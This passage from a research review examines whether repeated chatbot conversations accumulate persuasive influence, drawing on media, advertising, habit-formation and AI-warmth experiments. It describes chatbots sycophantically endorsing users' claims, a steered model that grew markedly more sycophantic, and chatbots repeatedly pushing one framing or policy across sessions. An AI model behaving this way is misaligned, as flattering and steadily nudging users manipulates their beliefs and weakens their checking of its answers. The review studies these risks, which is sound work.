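A chatbot may also repeat a framing without repeating any claim. It might describe speed cameras, police drones and facial recognition as "surveillance" in three separate conversations. Under the referential theory, this could strengthen the link between the police and surveillance in the user's memory and make a new claim about police spying seem more plausible. *Illusory implications* (2025) argues that incidental exposure to ideas can induce beliefs, which is consistent with this. But the paraphrases in the meta-analysis restated a single claim, so they are only weak evidence about a framing repeated across topics.

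Reactance, or resistance to being persuaded, could weaken the effect of repetition. Koch and Zerback's readers met the same sentence up to seven times in one article, from a man promoting his own project. Fazio and colleagues' participants met theirs up to 16 times over two weeks, from researchers with no visible stake in it, and their belief never fell as the repetitions increased. A chatbot that argues for the same policy in every session resembles the first case. One that repeats an assumption across unrelated answers resembles the second, and because this repetition is harder to notice, it is less likely to provoke resistance.

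With a sycophantic AI, the claim often comes from the user. For example, a user writes that her sister is selfish, and the AI repeats this approvingly. She already believes the claim, so her rating of it has less room to rise, and she has little reason to suspect persuasion. The AI also endorses the claim rather than just repeating it. In the meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.70 when researchers had marked a statement as true and 0.43 when they hadn't indicated whether it was true, although this difference did not hold under every method of filling in missing data.

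For someone who encounters the same claim in 300 conversations, the logarithmic formula predicts a total gain in belief 8.2 times that from one exposure, because ln(301) is 8.2 times ln(2). If belief instead levels off after about nine exposures, as Hassan and Barber's averages suggest, the total gain is only about twice that from one exposure. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the 27 exposures tested here, and neither accounts for what people forget over a year.

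Forgetting matters most when the claim comes up rarely. About a fifth of the immediate gain is left after a month, according to Henderson and colleagues' figures. If a claim comes up once a month, and each repetition adds as much as the first and fades in the same way, the long-run total in the accumulation model is only about 1.3 times the gain from a single exposure.

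## What has media research found about larger and longer doses?

The experiments on repeated claims went no further than showing people a sentence 27 times or sending them text messages for two weeks. Television viewers and newspaper readers get much larger doses over many years, and researchers have studied the effects for more than half a century. This research covers broadcasts, advertisements and social media feeds rather than chatbots, but some of it follows people who hear the same side day after day.

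### Years of television

In the late 1960s the American communication researcher George Gerbner began to develop cultivation theory, the idea that years of watching television gradually make viewers see the world as more like what is shown on the screen. Television drama contained far more violent crime than American life did, so he expected people who watched a lot to overestimate their own risk of becoming victims. A typical cultivation study asks people how much they watch and what they believe about the world, and checks whether the answers are related.

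A 2021 meta-analysis combined 3,842 such results from 406 samples, going back to the 1970s, and found an average correlation of .107. The square of .107 is about .011, so viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in people's beliefs. Under the conversion that Funder and Ozer describe, if half of all people are heavy viewers and half hold some belief, about 55% of heavy viewers and about 45% of light viewers hold it.

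Studies have found about the same correlation since the 1970s, but this doesn't show whether television's influence on an individual viewer grows between the ages of 30 and 60. Small samples produced larger correlations than large samples did, so unpublished weak results may have inflated this average too.

Self-selection is the main objection to the claim that television makes people fear crime. People in a dangerous neighbourhood have good reason both to fear crime and to stay in and watch television. Doob and Macdonald tested this in Toronto in 1979. After accounting for neighbourhood crime levels, they found no overall relationship between viewing and fear.

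Gerbner and his colleagues replied that television might have more influence on people whose surroundings resemble what they see on it, a difference that an average across neighbourhoods would hide. They also argued that comparing heavy and light viewers would miss any influence the two groups shared, because almost everyone in the United States was exposed to television. Even light viewers, they said, watched a fair amount and talked to people who watched more.

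The second argument is logically sound, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. Nobody can measure the shared influence without a group that television never reached, and it could just as well be zero. If all of the .107 is causal, it is the total effect of very long exposure, and the studies can't show whether viewers reached it in their first year or were still changing after thirty years.

Some newer observational studies record what people see instead of asking them. *No Polarization From Partisan News* (Wojcieszak, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2021) combined two-wave surveys of 303 and 904 people with twelve months of their web browsing, about 38 million visits in all, and found no polarisation from partisan news. Browsing records measure the dose much better than viewers' guesses at their daily hours, but the participants still chose their own news.

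### The same advertisement, ten times

Advertising researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding how often each participant sees an advertisement. In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) combined the results of such experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure.

A common explanation for the peak in attitudes is that repetition has two opposing effects. Over the first few exposures, an unfamiliar advertisement becomes easier to take in and more pleasant, which advertisers call wear-in. Boredom and irritation grow more slowly at first, but eventually each exposure adds more annoyance than liking, which advertisers call wear-out. During wear-out, people like the product less even though they remember the advertisement better than before.

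So the same dose can increase one outcome and reduce another. If a chatbot study measured only how well people remembered the chatbot's arguments, it might show a steady increase while their agreement was already falling.

The figure of ten comes from advertising experiments and probably doesn't carry over directly to other settings. New Neuromarketing's *Want to get your brand ‘on top of mind’*, a summary for marketers, reports that repetition improves attitudes more when exposures are spread out and people are not very involved. Hassan and Barber also found no decline in belief after people saw a trivia statement 27 times, perhaps because nobody was trying to sell anything. The advertising experiments are the best evidence here that the effect of repetition rises and then falls, and they suggest that the effect of an obvious sales pitch can peak fairly early.

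### How fast campaign advertising fades

Advertising experiments usually measure attitudes soon after the last exposure, but political scientists have followed the effects of some real campaigns for longer. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, which spent about $2 million on the experiment. They randomly chose when the television and radio advertisements would start in each media market and how many would run, and tracked opinion by telephone.

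J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, close to zero, so the effects of weekly doses would not have accumulated.

The Texas experiment couldn't show how quickly the effect had faded within that week. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how quickly such effects fade using daily data from the 2000 presidential campaign. Pollsters interviewed a new sample of voters every day, about 12,000 people in total between 1 September and the election. The researchers matched each interview to the advertisements that ran in that person's area that day and over the previous six weeks. In the most contested states, the average household could see close to 40 presidential advertisements a day.

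An advertisement seen on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect per viewing as one seen in the previous six weeks. The 7% of people who never watched television news showed no effect, which suggests that the effect came from the advertisements and not another part of the campaign. The researchers estimated that the effect had a half-life of about four days, but this depends heavily on the assumed shape of the decay. A constant rate gives 11 days, while a curve that drops steeply and then flattens gives two. Depending on the curve, about 5 to 10% of an advertisement's effect remained after six weeks.

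In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the effect had a half-life of only one or two days, and no lasting effect was detectable. At that rate, between 1% and 9% of the original effect remains after a week, which fits the Texas result well. However, few of the 2006 races had much early advertising, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to see.

If the effect of advertising has a half-life of four days and the amount of advertising is the same every day, the accumulation model gives a total effect about 6.3 times that of one day. Advertisements from the last seven days would account for about 70% of that total. Hill and colleagues calculated that the last week accounted for about half of the effect that survived to Election Day in 2000, and the five weeks before it for the other half. Older advertisements therefore contributed more than a constant four-day half-life predicts.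 This would happen if most of the effect faded quickly and a small part lasted.

This evidence is more about decay than accumulation. Hill and colleagues' statistical model added up the surviving effects of each day's advertising, so they assumed that these effects accumulate without testing whether they do. The advertising was also not randomly assigned, although the researchers adjusted for many other influences.

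Hill and colleagues explain the two speeds by how people form opinions. Most people don't think much about a political message when they hear it. If a pollster calls, they answer from whatever comes to mind, which soon no longer includes the message. A minority judge each message as it arrives and update a running impression of the candidate, which can last after they have forgotten the reasons for it. Hill and colleagues also point out that even an effect that fades quickly can persist if the messages never stop. This could happen to a daily chatbot user if the chatbot keeps pushing the same way.

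### Two news articles, and then four

Several experiments have tested whether a second or fourth message adds to the effect of the first. Many of them use news frames, which emphasise some aspects of an issue over others. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a Difference a Day Makes*, had 1,324 people read an article that presented Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union, as either an economic opportunity or an economic risk. Some participants read a second article 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later, with either the same frame or the opposite one.

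A second article with the same frame did not reliably strengthen the effect. When the frames conflicted, people's views mostly ended up closer to the frame they had read last. Someone who read about risks and then opportunities became more favourable at every delay, while the opposite order had a clear effect only when the delay was a week or more. The latest article seemed to replace the earlier one's influence rather than add to it. But the researchers divided participants among 24 conditions, averaging about 55 people each, so they could easily have missed a modest gain from repetition.

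A later experiment used more articles and got a different result. *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time* (Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 296 people in the Netherlands about spending on care for the elderly. One group read a single article for or against a proposal to spend more. The other read four different articles with the same slant, one at the start and the others after a day, a week and two weeks. The table shows the gap on a 7-point scale between people who read positive articles and people who read negative ones.

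| Articles read | After the first article | Two weeks after the start | Six weeks after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Four | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

The drop from 0.45 to 0.13 implies a half-life of about eight days for a single article. If each of the four articles had the same effect as the first and faded at this rate, the gap right after the fourth would be

0.50 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.32 + 0.29) = 1.07

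The actual gap was 1.12, so there is no sign that later articles had less effect. With the same half-life, the gap should have shrunk to about 0.1 four weeks later, but it was still 0.48. Repetition seems to have made the effect last longer as well as increasing its size.

With so few people, each of these gaps could be off by 0.3 or 0.4 points either way, so the close match at two weeks is partly luck. The growth was also statistically significant only for the negative articles. The six-week comparison favours the group that read four articles, because they had read their last one four weeks earlier, while the single-article group had read theirs six weeks earlier. This can't explain the whole difference, since most of the single article's effect had gone after two weeks. The experiment is suggestive evidence that effects accumulate over a few exposures, but Lecheler, Keer and colleagues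 say it can't show whether the effect would keep growing.

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic about measuring accumulation, concluding in *Dynamic Persuasion* that it is "effectively unknowable in an experimental framework". They gave Americans either one short article about legalising marijuana or two, a week apart, in the style of Fox News or its liberal rival MSNBC. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one, so the study couldn't show whether a second article strengthened or reversed the effect. They calculated that they would need more than 12,000 participants to detect a difference between one article and two, even if the second had as much effect as the first and they dropped one of the two channels.

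I think that conclusion is too broad, because the calculation only compares two short articles with one. A trial whose groups differ more in dose, like the one with up to 20 sessions, would need far fewer people if the effects did add up.

### A month of CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used a much larger dose. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American news channel. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a more liberal competitor, while the other 459 kept their usual habits. In September 2020 the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 25 hours over the 30 days that Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* gives as the length of the experiment.

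The researchers did not tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, so the result measures the combined effect of adding CNN and losing any Fox viewing it displaced. Because their budget was limited, they tested only one direction, paying Fox viewers to watch CNN. They chose this direction because Donald Trump was president and they expected Fox, rather than CNN, to leave out bad news about the government. They would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been in office.

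Earlier research suggested that committed Fox viewers would simply dismiss whatever CNN told them. But when Broockman and Kalla surveyed everyone a few days after the month ended, the CNN group differed from the others on many questions:

| Statement | Difference in the CNN group |
|---|---|
| Many other countries controlled the coronavirus better than the United States | 6 points more likely to agree |
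| People should be able to vote by mail | 7 points more likely to agree |
| The president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus | 11 points less likely to agree |
| If Joe Biden wins, Black Lives Matter activists will shoot many more police officers | 13 points less likely to agree |

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the CNN group also rated Trump and other Republican politicians more negatively, and was less likely to believe that Fox would report something bad that Trump had done. A month of CNN changed what people believed about current events and how they judged the people involved, but it did not change their party identification or their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

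Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the others. Fox and CNN viewers had learned different facts. Learning also comes first in the title of PoliSciData's summary of the version published in 2025, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

Most of the differences had faded by a further survey about two months later, when the payments had ended and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox. The experiment can't show whether viewers forgot what they had learned or were persuaded back, because those who returned to Fox stopped hearing CNN's selection of facts and started hearing Fox's again. The September news was also old by then, so beliefs about that month's protests may have mattered less.

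The experiment shows only the total effect of a long dose, because Broockman and Kalla had no group that watched CNN for just one evening or one week. The first few hours might have produced almost the whole effect, or viewers might still have been changing their minds on day 30.

### Three months of altered feeds

Experiments during the 2020 US election lasted even longer, about three months. University researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of tens of thousands of users who had agreed to take part.

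Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced people's algorithmically ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content, but their views on political issues and their feelings about the other party did not become detectably more or less polarised. In a second experiment, the team removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Users saw far less political news and knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

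Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures they had chosen in advance, which included ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

Feeds may still have a cumulative influence, because these people had used Facebook for years before the study changed their feeds. Suppose the simplest version of the accumulation model holds, with a half-life of 30 days, and the feed had moved a user 10 points over those years. If her feed's daily push fell by a third, she would move back by about 2.9 points in three months, which a study of this size would easily detect. With a ceiling of 10 points and a daily push of 1 point, however, her total would start at about 8.3 and fall only to 7.6, a change that would be hard to detect even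 among 20,000 people. A null result can therefore mean that the feed has little influence, or that its influence levelled off long ago and a smaller dose is enough to maintain it.

Taking people off the platform is a better way to tell these apart. With a 30-day half-life, even a total that has levelled off should shrink by more than 60% in six weeks without exposure. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues also ran this experiment, paying some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The effects on polarisation and on opinions of the candidates were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

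This is fairly strong evidence that feeds do not have a large influence that fades when people stop using them, at least on these attitudes. A permanent influence from earlier years would not have shown up, because six weeks away would not undo it. The election was also an unusual time. Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm to reduce misinformation around the vote, so the control group in the feed experiments was not using the normal feed.

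The Fox viewers who watched CNN changed their minds after about a month, while the Facebook users had not after three, so length of exposure can't explain the difference. CNN gave the Fox viewers hours of reporting they had seldom heard before, while the changes to Facebook mostly rearranged or removed familiar kinds of material. How much of the content is new to people may matter more than how long they see it.

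### From broadcasts to conversations

A chatbot's user has to read its answer and write something back, which probably makes her consider the argument more carefully than a viewer considers an advertisement. The viewer doesn't have to think of an objection, and the advertisement couldn't respond to one. According to Hill and colleagues, careful thought makes a change of opinion last. Consistent with this, the effects in the AI persuasion experiments had half-lives of roughly 22 to 109 days, much longer than the four days for presidential advertisements.

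The conversation itself may not be the reason, though. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on college fees for immigrants, the effect of a teacher's video lasted about as well as the chatbot's. Both groups were paid to focus on an unfamiliar issue, whereas the voters in 2000 saw dozens of advertisements a day about two candidates they already knew. Each campaign was also constantly trying to counter the other's advertising, which complicates the comparison.

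Wear-out may start later with a chatbot than the peak at about ten exposures suggests, because a chatbot can vary its wording and examples. But it might start sooner than that if users notice that every conversation leads to the same conclusion.

Hours of use are a poor basis for comparison too. The CNN viewers spent most of their 25 hours watching political coverage during an election campaign, while 25 hours with a chatbot may include hardly any politics. The media experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of agreement or flattery, since a news channel can't praise an individual viewer's ideas.

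Television also sends everyone the same programme. A viewer who becomes a little more worried about crime can watch more crime coverage, but her worry doesn't change the coverage itself. A chatbot user who becomes a little more worried will probably ask different questions and so get different answers. A small change of opinion after one conversation can therefore change the content of the next. Studies that pay people to watch a channel for a month can't reproduce this.

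## Does regular use turn into a habit that raises exposure?

In most of the media experiments, someone else decided how much viewers saw. Researchers paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, and a campaign decided how often its advertisements would run. Chatbot users choose when to start a session, and what they did yesterday may affect whether they start one today. The accumulation model treats the number of sessions as fixed in advance, but if regular use becomes a habit, that number depends partly on earlier sessions.

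### What counts as a habit

Psychologists define a habit as behaviour that a familiar context triggers with little deliberation, because the person has often done the same thing in that context. Someone who opens a chatbot whenever she starts an email, before considering whether she needs help, has a habit, but a colleague who decides each time does not, even if both open it equally often.

People can keep up a habit without liking the result. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some people received stale popcorn. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to overeat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand, they ate less of it if it was stale.

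People may also use a chatbot often out of need rather than habit. An employee whose firm requires her to use one may open it 20 times a day and stop when she changes jobs. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) follows economists in defining addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, in which people intend to use something less and then fail to. The paper points out that a habit alone need not make anyone worse off.

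People who want to stop a habit often fail. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, report that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit and fewer than one in ten succeed each year, though nicotine makes smoking an extreme case. People can also come to want something more while liking it less, as they did with an AI in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

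### Two routes from habit to influence

Exercise researchers distinguish habitually choosing to do something from habitually carrying it out. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* calls these habitual instigation and habitual execution. With a chatbot, habitual instigation would mean opening it without deciding to, and habitual execution would mean reading and accepting its answers without much thought.

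Habitual instigation, or starting a session out of habit, would increase the number of sessions. Suppose a habit takes someone from three sessions a week to six, each session adds 1 point, and the half-life is 30 days. In the simplest accumulation model, their long-run total rises from about 19 points to 38. With a ceiling of 10 points, it rises only from 6.8 to 8.1, because they were already close to the limit.

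Only sessions that bear on the same belief count towards this total. Someone in the habit of using a chatbot to tidy up emails gets more exposure to its tone and its tendency to agree with her, but probably not to its arguments about immigration.

Going through a session out of habit could make it more influential by lowering scrutiny. Someone who has accepted a hundred answers without trouble may not ask whether the next one is right. In the experiments on repeated claims, repetition had a much larger effect on people who had only read a statement than on people who had first judged whether it was true. A habitual user who reads without judging might therefore be more open to repeated claims.

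A user who hardly thinks about an answer may remember less of it. Hill and colleagues, writing about campaign advertising, proposed that opinions last longer when people judge a message as it arrives. Lower scrutiny would probably make a user more likely to act on a wrong answer right away, but its effect on her long-term opinions is harder to predict.

### How fast habits form

In *How are habits formed*, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) tracked new habits day by day. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to repeat a healthy behaviour of their choice in the same daily situation for 84 days, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated statements about how automatic the behaviour felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42.

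The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

score on day x = a − b × e^(−c × x)

Here a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets the speed. The median values were 35 for a, 30 for b and 0.042 for c. Someone with these values would start at 5 and gain about 1.2 points on the first day. She would be halfway to the plateau after 16 or 17 days. By day 66 she would be at about 33 and gaining less than 0.1 points a day.

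The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study ended after 84 days. Of the 96 volunteers, 14 dropped out, and the curve fitted only 39 of the other 82 well, so all these figures come from those 39 people. They had repeated their behaviour relatively consistently, so 66 days is typical of fairly diligent volunteers. Missing a single day made little difference.

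The scores have a weakness, because they rely on people noticing their own automatic behaviour. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) avoids this by using records of what people did. Buyalskaya and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a person would go to the gym from the context, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They did the same for handwashing in hospitals, and considered a habit formed once a person's behaviour was about as predictable as it would get.

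Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* describes gym records covering over 30,000 people across four years, and hospital records covering over 3,000 staff across almost 100 shifts. The gym habit took about six months on average to form, and the handwashing habit a few weeks. More predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme encouraging them to go more often, as one would expect if they were acting from habit. Still, predictable behaviour isn't always automatic. Someone whose only free evening is Tuesday may go to the gym every Tuesday and have to talk herself into it each time.

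*Time to Form a Habit*, a meta-analysis by Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), covers 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies reported how long habits took to form. Two gave medians of 59 and 66 days, and the averages in the others ranged from 91 to 154 days. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Across 12 studies, habit scores were 0.69 standard deviations higher after the programmes than before, but Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias.

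Opening a chatbot takes seconds and can happen many times a day, so it is more like washing one's hands than going to the gym. A heavy user might therefore form the habit within weeks, though this is a guess based on other behaviours. Chatbot use may lack a stable trigger if people ask about a recipe one day and a tax form the next. People can also use a chatbot for years because it is useful, without forming a habit. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, argues that habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain a change in behaviour.

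### Three weeks of payment

The best experiment on digital habits, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), concerns social media. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the analysis covered 1,933 of them. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks, and told them about the offer three weeks before it began.

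| Period | Reduction in daily use, compared with the unpaid group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes |

The last two rows are the evidence for habit formation. By then the researchers were no longer paying anyone to stay off their phone, so both groups had the same reasons to use these apps. Because the researchers had chosen the paid group at random, the remaining difference most likely came from the payment period. After using the apps less for three weeks, people probably felt less inclined to use them.

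Allcott and colleagues describe this with a stock of past use, s, which changes from one three-week period to the next:

new stock = ρ × (old stock + use in this period)

A larger stock makes people want to use the apps more. The share of the stock that carries over is ρ, which corresponds to r in the accumulation model. The difference between the groups shrank from 19 to 12 minutes in three weeks, which implies a half-life of about 32 days if it shrank at a constant percentage rate.

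This is habit in the economists' sense, meaning that past use affects present use. The experiment doesn't show that a context triggered the behaviour automatically. Some participants may have kept their use down because they had taken up something else in the evenings or moved an app off their home screen. The distinction matters fairly little for cumulative exposure, because in all these cases use in one month changes use in the next.

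Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, but they barely acted on that prediction. Cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, yet they reduced their use beforehand by only 5 minutes, 12% of the reduction expected under the researchers' model for people who fully account for their own habits. Knowing that a habit is forming may not do much to prevent it.

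### Habit as a multiplier

When use leads to more use, a small push can have a larger effect in the long run. Suppose a new feature gets someone to have one extra chatbot session a week, and every extra session leads to half a session later on through habit. That half-session leads to a quarter of a session, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

The feature eventually adds two sessions a week instead of one. If each extra session led to 0.2 more sessions, the feature would add only 1.25 a week.

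Allcott and colleagues found a multiplier of about this size for social media. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day. They treated this as a conservative estimate of how much self-control problems increase use, leaving out habit formation. When they included habit formation in their model, the estimated long-run effect was 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use, slightly more than double the estimate without it.

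The 48 minutes is an estimate from a model that assumes, among other things, that the stock decays at a constant rate. The participants weren't representative of American adults, and the experiment ran early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most of them were using their phones more than before. The multiplier for chatbots could be larger or smaller. Social media apps supply new posts whenever people open them, while a chatbot user usually has to think of something to ask.

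### Do people use chatbots more as time goes on?

A three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), reports that the share of participants using AI daily rose from 76.2% in the first wave to 95.7% in the third. These participants already used AI far more than the general public. The increase could reflect habit, but people also use a product more when it improves or when their colleagues start using it. Neither a rise in average use nor the survey figures on daily use can separate these causes.

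Conversation logs, by contrast, suggest that regular use does not turn into a habit that raises exposure. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with up to about 50 days per user. Behaviour across all users changed a good deal over time, but individual users changed comparatively little. In some groups, the number of messages per conversation fell significantly. Trends across a whole user base can therefore come largely from new users rather than from changes in existing users' behaviour.

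On the median curve from Lally and colleagues, almost 90% of the growth in automaticity happens within 50 days. If chatbot habits formed at that speed and strongly affected how people used the product, some sign of it should have appeared in these logs. But a habit can change why someone opens a chatbot without changing what they do in a conversation, and the number of messages per conversation doesn't measure the number of sessions. Neither study isolates the effect of past use the way the payment experiment does.

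### Do people stop checking the answers?

A habit of using a chatbot may cause people to check its answers less, but this is still conjecture. Several recent studies make it plausible without showing that it happens.

The closest study is *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), in which people answered questions about videos over three rounds. They could watch the relevant part of the video or ask an AI assistant. Over the rounds, 15% more participants asked the AI without watching that part when the videos were short, and 17% more when they were long.

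Three rounds are too few to establish a habit by Lally and colleagues' figures, and people may have just learned that asking was quicker. Some also became more careful when the assistant started giving deceptive answers. The share who asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones, though most people still didn't check in this way.

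*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) covers four weeks, a more realistic period. Judging by what participants wrote, 14 (21%) moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One wrote in the first week that she was getting better at judging stories, and by the fourth that she had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked them. This evidence comes from a small group of people describing their own behaviour, and the other 79% did not follow this pattern.

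In the three-wave study, participants' confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1% as daily use rose. But confidence is a poor measure of behaviour, because someone who doubts her ability to spot mistakes might give up checking or might look things up more often. The drop could also be a healthy correction if people were overconfident at first.

Counting how often people check answers can also mislead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some with high trust in chatbots accepted answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had told them. A warm conversational style also made people more inclined to trust the AI when they were unsure. These results concern trust and tone rather than repeated use, and habitual users do not necessarily trust chatbots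 more than other people do.

Even the effect of trust on checking is uncertain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews does not directly test whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use. It suggests that reliance may depend more on recent errors and the situation than on a stable level of trust. Checking could also become a habit. Someone who checks every medical answer against a health service's website may eventually do so without thinking.

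Researchers could test this directly by giving people a chatbot for several weeks and inserting one harmless wrong answer into a randomly chosen session. If people who saw the error in week four checked the answer less often than those who saw it in week one, repeated use had probably lowered their scrutiny. Each person should get only one such error, because noticing it could make them more careful afterwards.

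### Why assigned sessions hide the first route

Researchers could run that test in a trial with compulsory daily sessions, but such a trial can't show whether habit leads to more sessions, because the researchers fix the number. If everyone in a group has to have 20 sessions, a participant who would have stopped after three has as many as one who would have had 60. The trial measures the effect of 20 sessions, while the effect on someone in ordinary life also depends on how many sessions she has.

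The instructions and payments also replace the usual triggers. A participant may open the chatbot every weekday because she gets a reminder and £2, and stop when the reminders end. In the trial with 0, 1, 5 and 20 active sessions, the neutral chats would make habits even harder to detect, because every group talks to the chatbot equally often.

To measure this route, researchers could add a period of free use at the end of the trial. They would randomly assign people to a month of either daily chats or daily puzzles, then end the payments, give everyone the same access to the chatbot and count how often they opened it over the next six weeks. This design would temporarily increase use, whereas the social media experiment temporarily reduced it. If the chat group went on to have more sessions, a trial with only assigned sessions would have missed part of the chatbot's cumulative influence.

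## What changed when people talked to an AI every weekday for a month?

An experiment with assigned sessions can show how people's responses change when they come back, but not whether they would come back on their own. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, ran two such trials between April and June 2025. In the larger one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or 20 sessions. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session.

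The researchers wanted to know what happens when an AI system tries to befriend its users. In the survey before the month-long trial, 33% of participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How to make a chatbot warmer

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. Kirk and colleagues changed these numbers at one layer by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour in one direction:

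new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 examples written by AI models, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant reply to the same message. The friendly replies might include jokes, claims to have feelings or a life story, and signs of interest in the user. Training adjusted v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite.

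In the trials, each person randomly received one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). At 0 the model behaved as usual. Most results compare a warm model (the two positive values) with a cold one (the two negative values). Before the trials, 297 other people rated conversations. Their friendliness ratings rose linearly with λ, while the replies stayed about as coherent.

Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot halfway through to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. Friendliness then shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale in models that had only been given instructions, but by less than 0.25 points in the steered model. Over 20 sessions, participants would have had many chances to change the style of a chatbot that relied on instructions.

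Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the warm model was probably still more sycophantic than the cold one, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may come from the model agreeing with people more.

Kirk and colleagues randomised the strength of the behaviour but not the number of sessions. Increasing the strength did not always increase the effect. People found the model most engaging, most like a friend and most worth returning to at λ = 0.5, and liked it less at λ = 1. Ten sessions with a very warm chatbot therefore can't replace 20 with a moderately warm one. The researchers also scored 100 other models and put the typical model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak at 0.5.

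They also randomised the topic and the chatbot's memory. Half of the participants talked about their health, careers or relationships, and the other half discussed British policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of a proposal. In each group, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes.

### An appeal that wore off

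After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm model scored 11 points higher than the cold one. By the twentieth, its advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

Habituation to the AI's warmth accounts for only about half of the narrowing gap in engagingness between the warm and cold models. Engagingness ratings of the warm model fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of its style, while ratings of the cold model rose by 0.19 as people got used to it. The two models scored about the same on helpfulness throughout the month, so the narrowing gap is unlikely to come from people becoming careless with the sliders.

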